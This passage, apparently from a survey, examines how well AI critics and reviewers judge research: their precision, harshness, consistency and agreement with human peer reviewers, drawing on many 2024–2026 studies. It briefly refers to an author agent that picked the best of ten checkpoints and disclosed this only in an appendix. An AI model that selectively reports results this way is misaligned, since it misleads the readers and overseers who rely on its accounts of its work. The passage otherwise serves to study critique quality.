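A second part of the study tests the inference more directly, though on only one paper. Huang asked a new agent to criticise a paper about tiny transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony. The agent had a working reproduction of the paper's calculations, but it had to list its concerns before using any tools. It listed 14, including the two that later most weakened the paper's main claim. One was that the authors had assumed no electrical resistance where the metal contacts meet the device. Under an earlier version of the instructions, the agent studied the tools first and listed only five concerns,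 mostly ones the tools could easily test.

The agent's calculations then showed how much each concern mattered. The smallest transistor could perform as claimed only if its contact resistance were about a quarter of the lowest value ever measured for such materials. The agent also suspected that the paper's value for arsenic's energy gap, which electrons must cross, was too low. Its calculation raised the gap by 69%, but the current through the device changed by only 4%, so this concern was minor.

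The agent ran the calculations but still misinterpreted them. It drew a straight line through three vibration frequencies that should physically follow a curve, which gave a meaningless negative value. A workshop reviewer caught the mistake by reading the paper.

Running the code is therefore most useful for testing a suspicion and for finding wrong numbers that look plausible. A critic can find many other flaws by reading the code and logs and reasoning about what they imply. According to the guidelines for judges in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, many of the project's sharpest findings came from analysis alone. The guidelines reserve full reruns for numbers that look suspicious, can't be settled by inspection and take little compute to reproduce.

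## False alarms, severity and consistency

The critic that Shen and colleagues adapted to read agents' repositories flagged nearly all of them. A critic that flags this much misses few flaws, but only 30% of the flagged repositories had a mismatch between code and report. Picking repositories at random would have given 29%.

### Precision and the share of flawed experiments

Suppose a critic either flags an experiment or passes it. Its precision is then the share of flagged experiments that really are flawed. This depends on the detection rate, on the false-alarm rate (the share of sound experiments it flags) and on the prevalence (the share of all experiments that are flawed):

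precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

If 30 of 100 experiments are flawed, a critic that catches 70% of the flawed ones but also flags 20% of the sound ones will flag 21 flawed experiments and 14 sound ones, so its precision is 21/35, or 60%. If only 5 of the 100 are flawed, the same critic flags on average 3.5 flawed experiments and 19 sound ones, and its precision drops to about 16%. To get back to 60% while still catching 70% of the flawed experiments, it would have to flag no more than about 2.5% of the sound ones.

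An experiment that the critic passes is more likely to be sound when flaws are rare. If 30 experiments are flawed, 9 of the 65 that the critic passes are flawed (14%). If only 5 are flawed, the share falls to about 2%.

Precision on a test set can be misleading because it depends on how many of the projects are flawed. In the test by Luo and colleagues, half of the projects contained the pitfall, and the critic had a precision of 72% when it could read the logs and code. If only one project in ten had the pitfall, the same critic's precision would be 22%. Nobody knows how common such pitfalls are in experiments by author agents, and the rate probably varies a lot between agents and tasks.

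The share of flags that are false also differs from the share of sound papers that receive at least one false flag. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, about 3.6% of the flags raised by the system Reviewer2 were invalid, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer. If each review contained ten flags and the invalid ones were spread at random, 31% of papers would get at least one invalid flag from Reviewer2, and 83% would from CycleReviewer. Fewer papers would be affected if the invalid flags were concentrated in a few reviews. The true rates may be higher, because the model that checked the flags tended to accept them, especially generic ones.

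### Harsh verdicts on published papers

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles published that year in 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws, depending on the model. Hamroun concludes that the models both object to good papers and miss real flaws.

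The low detection rates are solid evidence because the flaws were known, but the harsh verdicts are harder to interpret. They count as errors only if the articles didn't need major changes, and published papers do have faults. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) describes how SAI, a group with a founder at the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the papers selected for talks at a leading machine-learning conference, which were the top 0.7% of submissions. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and only eight confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims. Many failures came from missing files or broken software, which doesn't make a result wrong, but a reviewer could reasonably have asked for working code.

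The differences between models are better evidence of error. On the same 200 articles, one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% and another for all of them. Giving every article the same verdict doesn't help readers identify the faulty ones, however many there are.

Another test of harshness is whether it decreases for better work. Ho and colleagues tested this with experiment proposals. When told to assume low soundness, their models rejected 63.8% of the proposals from papers that human reviewers had rated as sound. They rejected 61.3% of the proposals from papers that had also passed a further selection by the conference's senior committee members. If the models had been catching flaws that the reviewers missed, the second rate should have been noticeably lower. Most of the harshness was therefore probably error, although the committee may have selected papers partly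 for their importance.

A badly calibrated reviewer can still rank papers well. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compared scores from GPT-5.4 with decisions on real submissions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model scored the accepted one higher about 87% of the time. But with 60 as the passing score, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 51%, about the same as guessing. Nearly all of its scores must have been on the same side of 60. Moving the cutoff would fix that, but it wouldn't help a model that gives every paper the same verdict, because identical verdicts don't rank the papers.

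Some models are too generous instead. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. When the papers carried a statement that their authors had used no AI, three of the reviewers rated at least 96% of them "weak accept" or higher. For comparison, the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026. Harshness varies between AI reviewers, so anyone who relies on a critic's verdicts needs to know how often that critic objects.

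### True flags that don't matter

Even a correct flag can waste the reader's time. Suppose that 5 of the 30 flawed experiments in the example have a flaw that overturns the conclusion, and that the critic catches these at the same rate as the others. Of the 35 experiments it flags, an average of 3.5 have such a flaw. The conclusions of the other nine in ten still hold, perhaps with some rewording. If the critic doesn't rate severity, a person has to read all 35 critiques to find the ones that matter.

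The same problem arises within a single review. A reader who has time for only five of twenty flags, and picks them at random, has a 25% chance of seeing the decisive one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) uses this idea to compare reviews of different lengths. It measures how many of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers also appear in an AI review. AI reviews are usually longer, so to avoid rewarding length alone, it also computes the average result for random selections of the AI's flags, each as large as a typical human reviewer's list.

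The order of flags in a review matters because readers don't usually pick them at random. In *PRISM*, both AI and human reviewers nearly always put critical flaws, which mostly concerned the core method, before minor ones, which mostly concerned presentation. This ordering is more encouraging than that of the subagents described at the start, which gave serious and minor concerns similar weight. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts who rated individual comments also judged the AI reviewers' correct points to be significant more often than those of the top-rated human reviewer.

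A critic that ranks its flags sensibly can still spend too much attention on the wrong part of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) finds that the latest models tend to draw their criticism from the appendix. Much of an appendix has no bearing on the main claim, though this focus might be useful if the author agent admits only there that it picked the best of ten checkpoints.

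A flag's severity depends on how much the conclusion would change if the flag were correct. In the honesty experiment, the choice of checkpoint could account for up to three of the five points, while labelling the chart axis would not affect the conclusion. Judging severity sometimes requires a calculation, as it did for the energy gap that Huang's agent questioned.

### Repeating the same review

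If a critic gives a different verdict each time it reads the same report, its verdict depends partly on chance. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, who collected almost 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

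Voss regards this as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If a model gave its usual score 94% of the time, independently on each run, it would do so ten times in a row for only about 54% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5–100% of papers. Differences this small matter mainly for papers near the cutoff.

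Other studies also find large differences in consistency between models. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a point for four of the models, but 1.24 points for the least consistent. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Claude Sonnet changed its rating between two reviews of the same paper in only 6% of cases when asked for a rating alone.

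Consistency on individual points doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict. *Into the Unknown* used models to grade agents' attempts at open research questions against a checklist, and a submission had to pass every item at a given stage. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6-Astra on individual items. But it gave the same overall grade in all four runs to 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6-Astra. Opus's grades seem to have varied more often on items that decided the outcome, whereas GPT-6-Astra's varied on submissions that had already failed for other reasons.

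A critic can be consistent and still be wrong. One that rejects every submission, for example, will always agree with itself. GPT-6-Astra's self-agreement on the later stages was perfect partly because it had rejected every submission at the earlier ones.

### Disagreement at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required AI agents to be the main authors of its papers and used three models as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three received the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on papers with known human scores. The models scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

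Differences in the averages are easy to correct, for example by adding about two points to each of GPT-5's scores. But the models also disagreed about which papers were better. The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.48, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected the authors had shown only their positive results.

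*Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), a separate analysis of the conference's public reviews, found that the highest and lowest AI scores differed by at least three points on 49% of papers. Every AI review still reported the maximum confidence, 5 out of 5. Gemini used the whole scale and GPT-5 never went above 4, so ranking papers by the average of the three scores gave a result close to Gemini's own ranking. The analysis recommends putting the scores on a common scale before averaging. It also suggests sending a paper to a person when the most generous model gives it a very high score and the harshest gives it a very low one, which was the case for about a quarter of the papers.

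The analysis also praises one review that gave a paper the lowest score for citing a version of GPT-5, a model that the review called fictional. This was a false alarm, since GPT-5 existed and was one of the three reviewers. The reviewing model's training data probably ended before GPT-5 came out. Newer models have replaced all three reviewers, but any critic can make this mistake about work more recent than its training data.

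### Quotations, votes and second opinions

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to require the critic to quote the passage or line of code that each flag concerns. A program can check that the quotation is real and discard flags about text the critic invented. A quotation also lets the author agent or a person check the flag quickly. But it doesn't show that the critic has understood the passage. The flag that called GPT-5 fictional would have passed the quotation check, because the paper did cite that model. A web search would have exposed the mistake.

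Repeating the review can also help, depending on how the results are combined. The table shows what happens when the critic from the example of 100 experiments reviews each experiment three times, assuming its mistakes in one review are independent of those in the others.

| Flag an experiment if | Flawed experiments caught | Sound experiments flagged | Precision, 30 flawed | Precision, 5 flawed |
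|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single review flags it | 70% | 20% | 60% | 16% |
| any of three reviews flags it | 97% | 49% | 46% | 9% |
| at least two of three flag it | 78% | 10% | 76% | 28% |
| all three flag it | 34% | 0.8% | 95% | 69% |

MechEvalAgent counts a failure if it appears in even one of three reviews, while *Into the Unknown* takes a majority vote over four runs. But a vote removes only mistakes that vary from run to run. If the model misreads an equation the same way every time, every review will contain the same false alarm.

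Having a different model check the flags can reduce false alarms. Suppose the second model keeps 90% of the correct flags from a single review and throws out half of the false ones. Precision then rises from 60% to 73% if 30 of 100 experiments are flawed, and from 16% to 25% if 5 are, but the detection rate falls from 70% to 63%. A checker that accepts the first model's flags when in doubt, like the one in *PRISM*, would improve precision less.

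Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Letting the models discuss the papers didn't help, because they revised their judgments together and kept their shared errors. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None made the models' judgments independent and also improved the panel's scores. So the gains in the table are upper limits. For the same reason, a checker that looks for new evidence, by rerunning code or searching the literature, is likely to add more than one that only gives another opinion.

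### Turning a criticism into a statistical test

Some criticisms predict something that a program can measure. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built a critic around this idea. CriticAL reviews statistical models, which are sets of assumptions about how some data came about, and looks for ways in which the real data depart from those assumptions. It works as follows:

1. The user provides a description of the dataset, the code of the statistical model and a collection of artificial datasets that the fitted model has generated.
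2. A language model suggests where the data might violate the assumptions. For each suggestion, it writes a short Python function that reduces a dataset to one number, called a test statistic. If the statistical model assumes that extreme values are rare, for example, the function might measure how common they are.
3. CriticAL runs the function on all the artificial datasets. This gives the range of values to expect if the statistical model is right.
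4. It runs the function on the real data and calculates a p-value, the share of artificial datasets with a value at least as high as the real one. If 3 out of 1,000 are that high, the p-value is 0.003.
5. It corrects for the number of tests. With 24 independent tests and a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%. CriticAL therefore multiplies each p-value by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). The 0.003 becomes 0.072, which is above the threshold, so CriticAL drops the criticism.
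6. For each criticism that is left, a language model explains in plain words which assumption seems to fail.

Li and colleagues compared CriticAL with a simpler critic, a language model that looked at the data and the predictions and listed problems. They created data in which the level of radon depended on the floor of the house and the amount of uranium in the area. The dataset also contained two irrelevant variables, county and soil. The statistical model under review used only uranium, so the correct criticism was that it left out the floor. Each critic wrote twenty critiques. CriticAL kept five, four of which identified the missing floor variable. The fifth was a correct criticism of the model's range of radon levels, but it didn't identify the cause. The simpler critic gave generic advice, and models revised using this advice often included every available variable, even the irrelevant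 ones.

In a larger test, some of the statistical models were correct and others had a known fault. The share of correct models that CriticAL flagged stayed close to the chosen threshold, so a user can decide in advance what false-alarm rate to accept. At any given false-alarm rate, CriticAL also found more of the faults than standard checks of the mean and variance. But precision, the share of flagged models that are actually faulty, also depends on how common faults are. If 5 of 100 models are faulty, a critic with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 70% has a precision of only 42%.

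Auto-Psych, a system that runs psychology experiments online, uses a similar critic on new data. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to questions such as which sequences of coin flips people consider more random. After each experiment, a critic agent compares people's answers with answers simulated from the best current theory, and another agent uses the discrepancies to propose new theories. The resulting theories predicted people's choices better than leading ones from the literature.

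The same approach can test some criticisms of ordinary experiments. In the honesty experiment, a critic might suspect that choosing the best of ten checkpoints produced the five-point gain. It can simulate the experiment on the assumption that the new method has no effect and every checkpoint of both models has a true honesty rate of 73%. If the author agent had compared one checkpoint of each model, a gap of five points or more in favour of the new method would appear about 4% of the time. With the best of ten independent checkpoints on one side, that rises to about 20%. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the true figure is probably between the two. The critic can then report how easily the selection could have produced the gap, instead of only saying that it might have.

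Many important criticisms don't fit this form. For example, simulating the reported scores can't show that the standard method deserved twenty rounds of tuning, or that testing whether a model admits ignorance is a poor way to measure honesty. The critic also has to judge severity separately from statistical significance, because with enough data a test will detect a discrepancy too small to affect any conclusion.

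## How critics compare with human peer reviewers

"As good as peer review" can mean at least four things. An AI critic might recommend accepting or rejecting the same papers as human reviewers. Its individual criticisms might be correct as often as theirs. It might catch as many known errors. Or editors and authors might prefer its reviews to human ones.

A critic can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a critic recommends rejecting the honesty paper because its figures are hard to read. The complaint may be correct, and the verdict matches that of a human reviewer who would reject the paper after noticing the ten checkpoints, but the critic has missed the error that mattered. The authors may still like the review if it is long and polite.

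Nearly all comparisons with human reviewers use papers written by people. The reviewers' side of the comparison is also less purely human than it was, because some reviewers now use AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports detection-tool results suggesting that AI wrote about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 outright and played some part in more than half.

### Agreement on the verdict

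Human reviewers often disagree with one another. In 2014 and again in 2021, the conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The rate would have been about 75% if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers. The committees agreed more than that, but even a critic that copied one of them perfectly would often contradict the other.

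Matching a human reviewer is therefore a modest achievement. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a public tool that its developers calibrated on ICLR reviews. Its scores agree with a human reviewer's about as closely as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other.

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared recommendations from AI and human reviewers with a cardiology journal's decisions on 40 manuscripts, half of them accepted and half rejected. They generated one AI review per manuscript, using Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and counted any recommendation other than "reject" as support for publication. The AI reviews matched the journal's decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority vote of the human reviewers matched it on 23 of the 32 manuscripts without a tied vote (71.9%).

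Zancanaro and colleagues tested too few manuscripts to support their claim that the AI reviews are "non-inferior". The test could easily have missed a true gap of 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also favours the human reviewers in one respect, because editors normally read the human reviews before they decide, which pulls their decisions towards the human recommendations. It may favour the models in another. They ran in deep research mode, which can search the web, and all forty papers have since been published, so a model might have found the journal's own version of an accepted paper.

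Some models rarely agree with human reviewers' decisions to reject a paper. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026), Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions, though that comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were a typical sample. Nobody had told the models how selective to be. Hamroun found that other models are harsh even towards published papers, so a model's verdicts reflect its default standard as much as its ability to find flaws.

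### Detection of known errors

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors since at least the 1990s. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript full of errors to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. About two thirds of those who responded did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?* (2008) describes a similar test by Schroter and colleagues at the *BMJ*. The first test manuscript contained nine major errors, and reviewers reported fewer than three on average. Some may have noticed more but stopped writing once they had enough reasons to reject the paper.

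The fairest way to compare people and models is to have them look for the same errors. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University described such an experiment in the NeurIPS tutorial *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). His team wrote a paper and three variants, each with one major error in a key contribution. Between 2022 and 2024, the variants went through ordinary review at a leading machine-learning conference and received 79 reviews. GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, found another only sometimes and with steering, and never found the third. The test used variants of a single paper, and Shah warns that the results may not generalise.

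Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, the three strongest systems caught 61–81% of planted errors, about twice the share that the *BMJ* reviewers reported, or more. But the tasks were different. Many of the planted errors in the Zubeldia tests were conflicting numbers, faulty equations and misreported sources, while medical reviewers mostly look for problems with a study's design and analysis. When Xu and colleagues tested people and models on the same planted limitations, people did far better than GPT-4o, but that model is long out of date. Direct tests of current models against practising reviewers are hard to find, so equal detection is the least well supported of the four meanings.

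### Whether individual criticisms are correct

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 human-written papers in their own subfields. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had already published the human reviews. To produce the AI reviews, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each review the manuscripts as they were before peer review. The models could also open the supplementary files, inspect and run any submitted code, and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper.

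The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first judged whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem exists in the paper and the reviewer stated it clearly. They then rated correct criticisms for significance, from 0 (better left out) to 2 (fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper). If a criticism had at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

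| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About 14–18% of the AI criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% of those from the top-rated human reviewer. This is a demanding standard, because the scientists chose the best of up to three human reviewers for each paper after reading all the reviews. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the top-rated human, while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. All three models beat the lowest-rated human.

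This result comes mainly from the models' significance scores, and significance is also where the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time. Random disagreement wouldn't favour the AI reviewers, but a preference the scientists shared for the kind of criticism AI writes could. The evidence scores partly reflect the instructions, because the models, but not the human reviewers, were told to back each criticism with quotations.

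The limit of five criticisms also matters, because a reviewer who can list only five problems has reason to leave out typos, which raises the share of criticisms that count as significant. By number rather than share, the top-rated humans did better, with 544 ratings that were good on all three counts against 259 for GPT-5.2. However, the limit may not explain GPT-5.2's higher share. When Kim and colleagues later let GPT-5.4 make up to fifteen criticisms, it made about twice as many as before, and an AI judge rated about 95% of them good, no lower than with the limit of five.

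The AI reviewers did less well when the scientists compared whole reviews. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 49% of cases, and the other two models' reviews in 30–32%. The same scientists gave GPT-5.2 a clear lead on individual criticisms from the same reviews.

### Recurring weaknesses

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' comments about the AI reviewers into 16 weaknesses and six strengths. Five weaknesses account for 189 of the 260 negative comments:

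- Ignoring the norms of a field (54 comments). GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to repeat the analysis. An expert replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internal and that nobody expects authors to release it.
- Excessive demands (46 comments). The reviewer asks for work that is unrealistic or beyond the scope of the paper.
- Overlooking what the paper contains (37 comments). Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction.
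- Repetition (28 comments). The three AI reviewers made the same points as one another.
- Vague or wordy reviews (24 comments). The authors can't tell what they should change.

The first two are mostly errors in judging severity. The AI reviewer usually describes the paper accurately but treats accepted practice as a serious flaw. Sometimes the objection is right, because a whole field can have a bad habit and an outsider may be the one to question it. But a critic that objects to a common practice should explain how that practice could change the paper's result.

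Critics also raise a simpler kind of false alarm when they overlook text in the report. Kim and colleagues attribute this to agents losing details when they summarise material that no longer fits in their context window. Before a critic flags a missing control or limitation, it should search the full report and the supplementary files for it.

The most common strength was statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), such as noticing that supposedly independent observations were not independent. Reading the submitted code came second (28 comments). In a paper on quantum wavefunctions, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code and found that a reader couldn't tell which version the authors had run. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The expert who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not regularly looking at code because it takes too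 long.

### What each side finds that the other misses

Human reviewers of the same paper raise mostly different points. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. A single AI reviewer covered 27%, so missing most of a person's criticisms doesn't distinguish an AI reviewer from a second human one.

Humans raised nothing similar to 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. About 82% of these were correct, nearly the same share as for criticisms that humans also made, but fewer were highly significant. These overlap figures depend on GPT-5.4, which classified pairs of criticisms as similar or not and matched manual labels on 93% of a test set.

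AI reviewers' criticisms overlap much more than people's do. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. A panel of AI reviewers therefore adds less than its size suggests. Three reviewers who each independently covered 27% of a person's criticisms would be expected to cover 61% together, but the three AI reviewers covered 46%. They commented on 83% of the sections, figures or claims that the person had criticised, but often made a different complaint.

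*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared the kinds of problem that AI and human reviewers find in 72 projects from a graduate course on time series at the University of Michigan. In each project, two or three students fitted a model to data such as case counts from an epidemic. About five other students reviewed the report, with access to the code, and the instructor checked their points and combined them into one review. Four versions of a Claude Code agent, all running on Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the same projects and could read and run the code.

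The agents raised 32–36% of the human reviewers' points on average. Lee and colleagues stress that this overlap is low, but it is no lower than the overlap between two human reviewers of a *Nature*-family paper. The agents and the human reviewers differed in the type of problem they raised.

The agents often found bugs that changed a computation without causing an error message. One group modelled a disease in which recovered people can lose their immunity and be infected again. The code calculated the number losing immunity from the number currently infected instead of the number recovered. All four agents noticed this error, which the human reviewers missed. Another group compared a disease model with a version that included immigration. According to one agent, the code never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so both sides of the comparison had almost certainly run without it.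 Lee and colleagues inspected the code and found support for this. A critic that accepted the report's label would have treated two identical models as different.

The human reviewers raised 271 points that all four agents missed. Of these, 29% concerned the argument, such as whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, and 28% concerned the interpretation of statistics. For example, people recognised that a flat curve meant the data could not determine a parameter, where a less careful reader might have blamed the fitting procedure. People also noticed poor figures, and they more often suggested how to change a model that fitted badly, whereas the agents tended only to point out the bad fit.

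Instructions changed what the agents looked for but not how much their objections overlapped with people's. Three of the four agents had a checklist of good practice. In one semester, an agent with the checklist objected in about 13 of 16 projects that there was no simpler model for comparison, while the agent without it never did. But only the agent without a checklist noticed that immigration was missing.

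Sonnet 4.6 wasn't the strongest model available at the time, and student projects probably contain more mistakes than journal papers. Other agents judged which points matched, and when Lee and colleagues checked a sample, they considered 75% of the matches clearly right, 7% wrong and the rest debatable. Nobody verified most of the agents' additional findings. Still, the broad pattern fits the comments on the *Nature*-family papers. In the interpretability projects described earlier, the human judges and MechEvalAgent also each found failures that the other missed.

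### Which reviews editors and authors prefer

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favourable result for AI. The study used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality, and former journal editors said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

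In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with only the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions for reviewers, and once with web search and a prompt written for AI. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas that applied to the manuscript, including methods, weaknesses and sources. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

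The AI review ranked higher than the human review in 87–100% of pairs, both overall and in every area. GPT-5.5 made its main overall judgment from the two reviews alone, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true. In a later test, it also had the manuscript and preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. King and Worthington separately checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate and cited no invented sources.

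An AI judge may rate AI reviews higher because of their writing style. To test this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in AI style, and also compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews stayed ahead in both tests. The length test was needed because longer reviews can impress readers even when the extra text adds nothing. In an experiment presented at the NeurIPS tutorial, researchers gave reviews that the organisers had padded with useless text an average score of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

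Three former journal editors also judged the same ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. This is the best evidence that people as well as models prefer the AI reviews, but it is weak. If the 30 judgments were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and because they cover only ten pairs, it could be even lower.

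Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists further objections: few of the papers were qualitative, a language model had generated the criteria for judging the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics. The last objection is the most serious for finding flaws, because an editor from outside the field can tell whether a review is clear, specific and thorough, but can't always tell when its main criticism is wrong.

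King and Worthington cite two medical comparisons with opposite results. In the cardiology study, the researchers removed typical signs of AI style from the reviews, and two editors then scored them for seven qualities without knowing who had written them. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4, and one of the larger gaps was in precision. But Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and awareness of context.

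*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes the largest trial, which took place at the AI conference AAAI. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system ran on GPT-5 and finished in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions on how to improve a paper, but thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues. Verma reports that about half of the responding committee members and chairs agreed that the AI reviews had found issues people would have missed. About one in seven said that an AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not.

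These are opinions, and everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also have an interest in the outcome. Another experiment from the NeurIPS tutorial found that authors rate positive reviews more highly, even after allowing for other factors.

### Why the results conflict

Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers were wrong roughly twice as often as the best human reviewer. But King and Worthington found that AI reviewers were wrong only roughly a third as often as well-paid experts.

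The difference in models explains some of this, since King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8 and Kim and colleagues used Opus 4.5. But a newer model isn't always a better reviewer. On an automatic benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study, Opus 4.7 covered 39% of the best human criticisms and Opus 4.5 covered 38%, and a smaller share of Opus 4.7's criticisms were good than of Opus 4.5's.

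The tasks also differed. rapidPeer asked its reviewers to help authors revise a draft and not to dwell on whether the paper met a particular standard. Language models are well suited to writing thorough lists of constructive suggestions. Reviewers for *Nature Communications* had to decide whether they believed the result, which often takes knowledge of how a specialised field works.

The largest difference is probably in what counted as an error. King and Worthington compared a review's claims with the manuscript. This catches reviewers who misremember a table, which people writing from memory do more often than models, but it misses criticisms that describe the manuscript correctly and get the science wrong. Kim and colleagues relied on scientists from the same subfield, who could catch both kinds of error.

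The choice of measure can also explain why the results for *BMJ Open* and the cardiology journal differed. Different people rarely repeat one another's criticisms, so measuring how varied the criticisms are favours human reviewers as a group. Clarity, balance and precision are scored separately for each review, which favours a consistent writer. In the cardiology study, the AI reviews' total scores varied less than half as much as the human reviews' scores.

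### The case for replacing human reviewers

Supporters of replacing human reviewers with AI argue that AI should be compared with the reviewers journals actually get. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, suggests comparing it with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. The rapidPeer reviewers were far better than that, and the AI reviews were still better than theirs. Disagreement with human verdicts is a weak objection when two human committees disagree about half of the accepted papers. AI is also faster, taking two to six minutes where the cardiology journal's reviewers took a median of 17 days.

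Most of the weaknesses were also recorded in models that have since been replaced. Models with longer memory should make fewer criticisms that result from overlooking text, and an editor could describe the field's norms in the prompt. Some agents already read the experiment's code, which human reviewers rarely have time to do.

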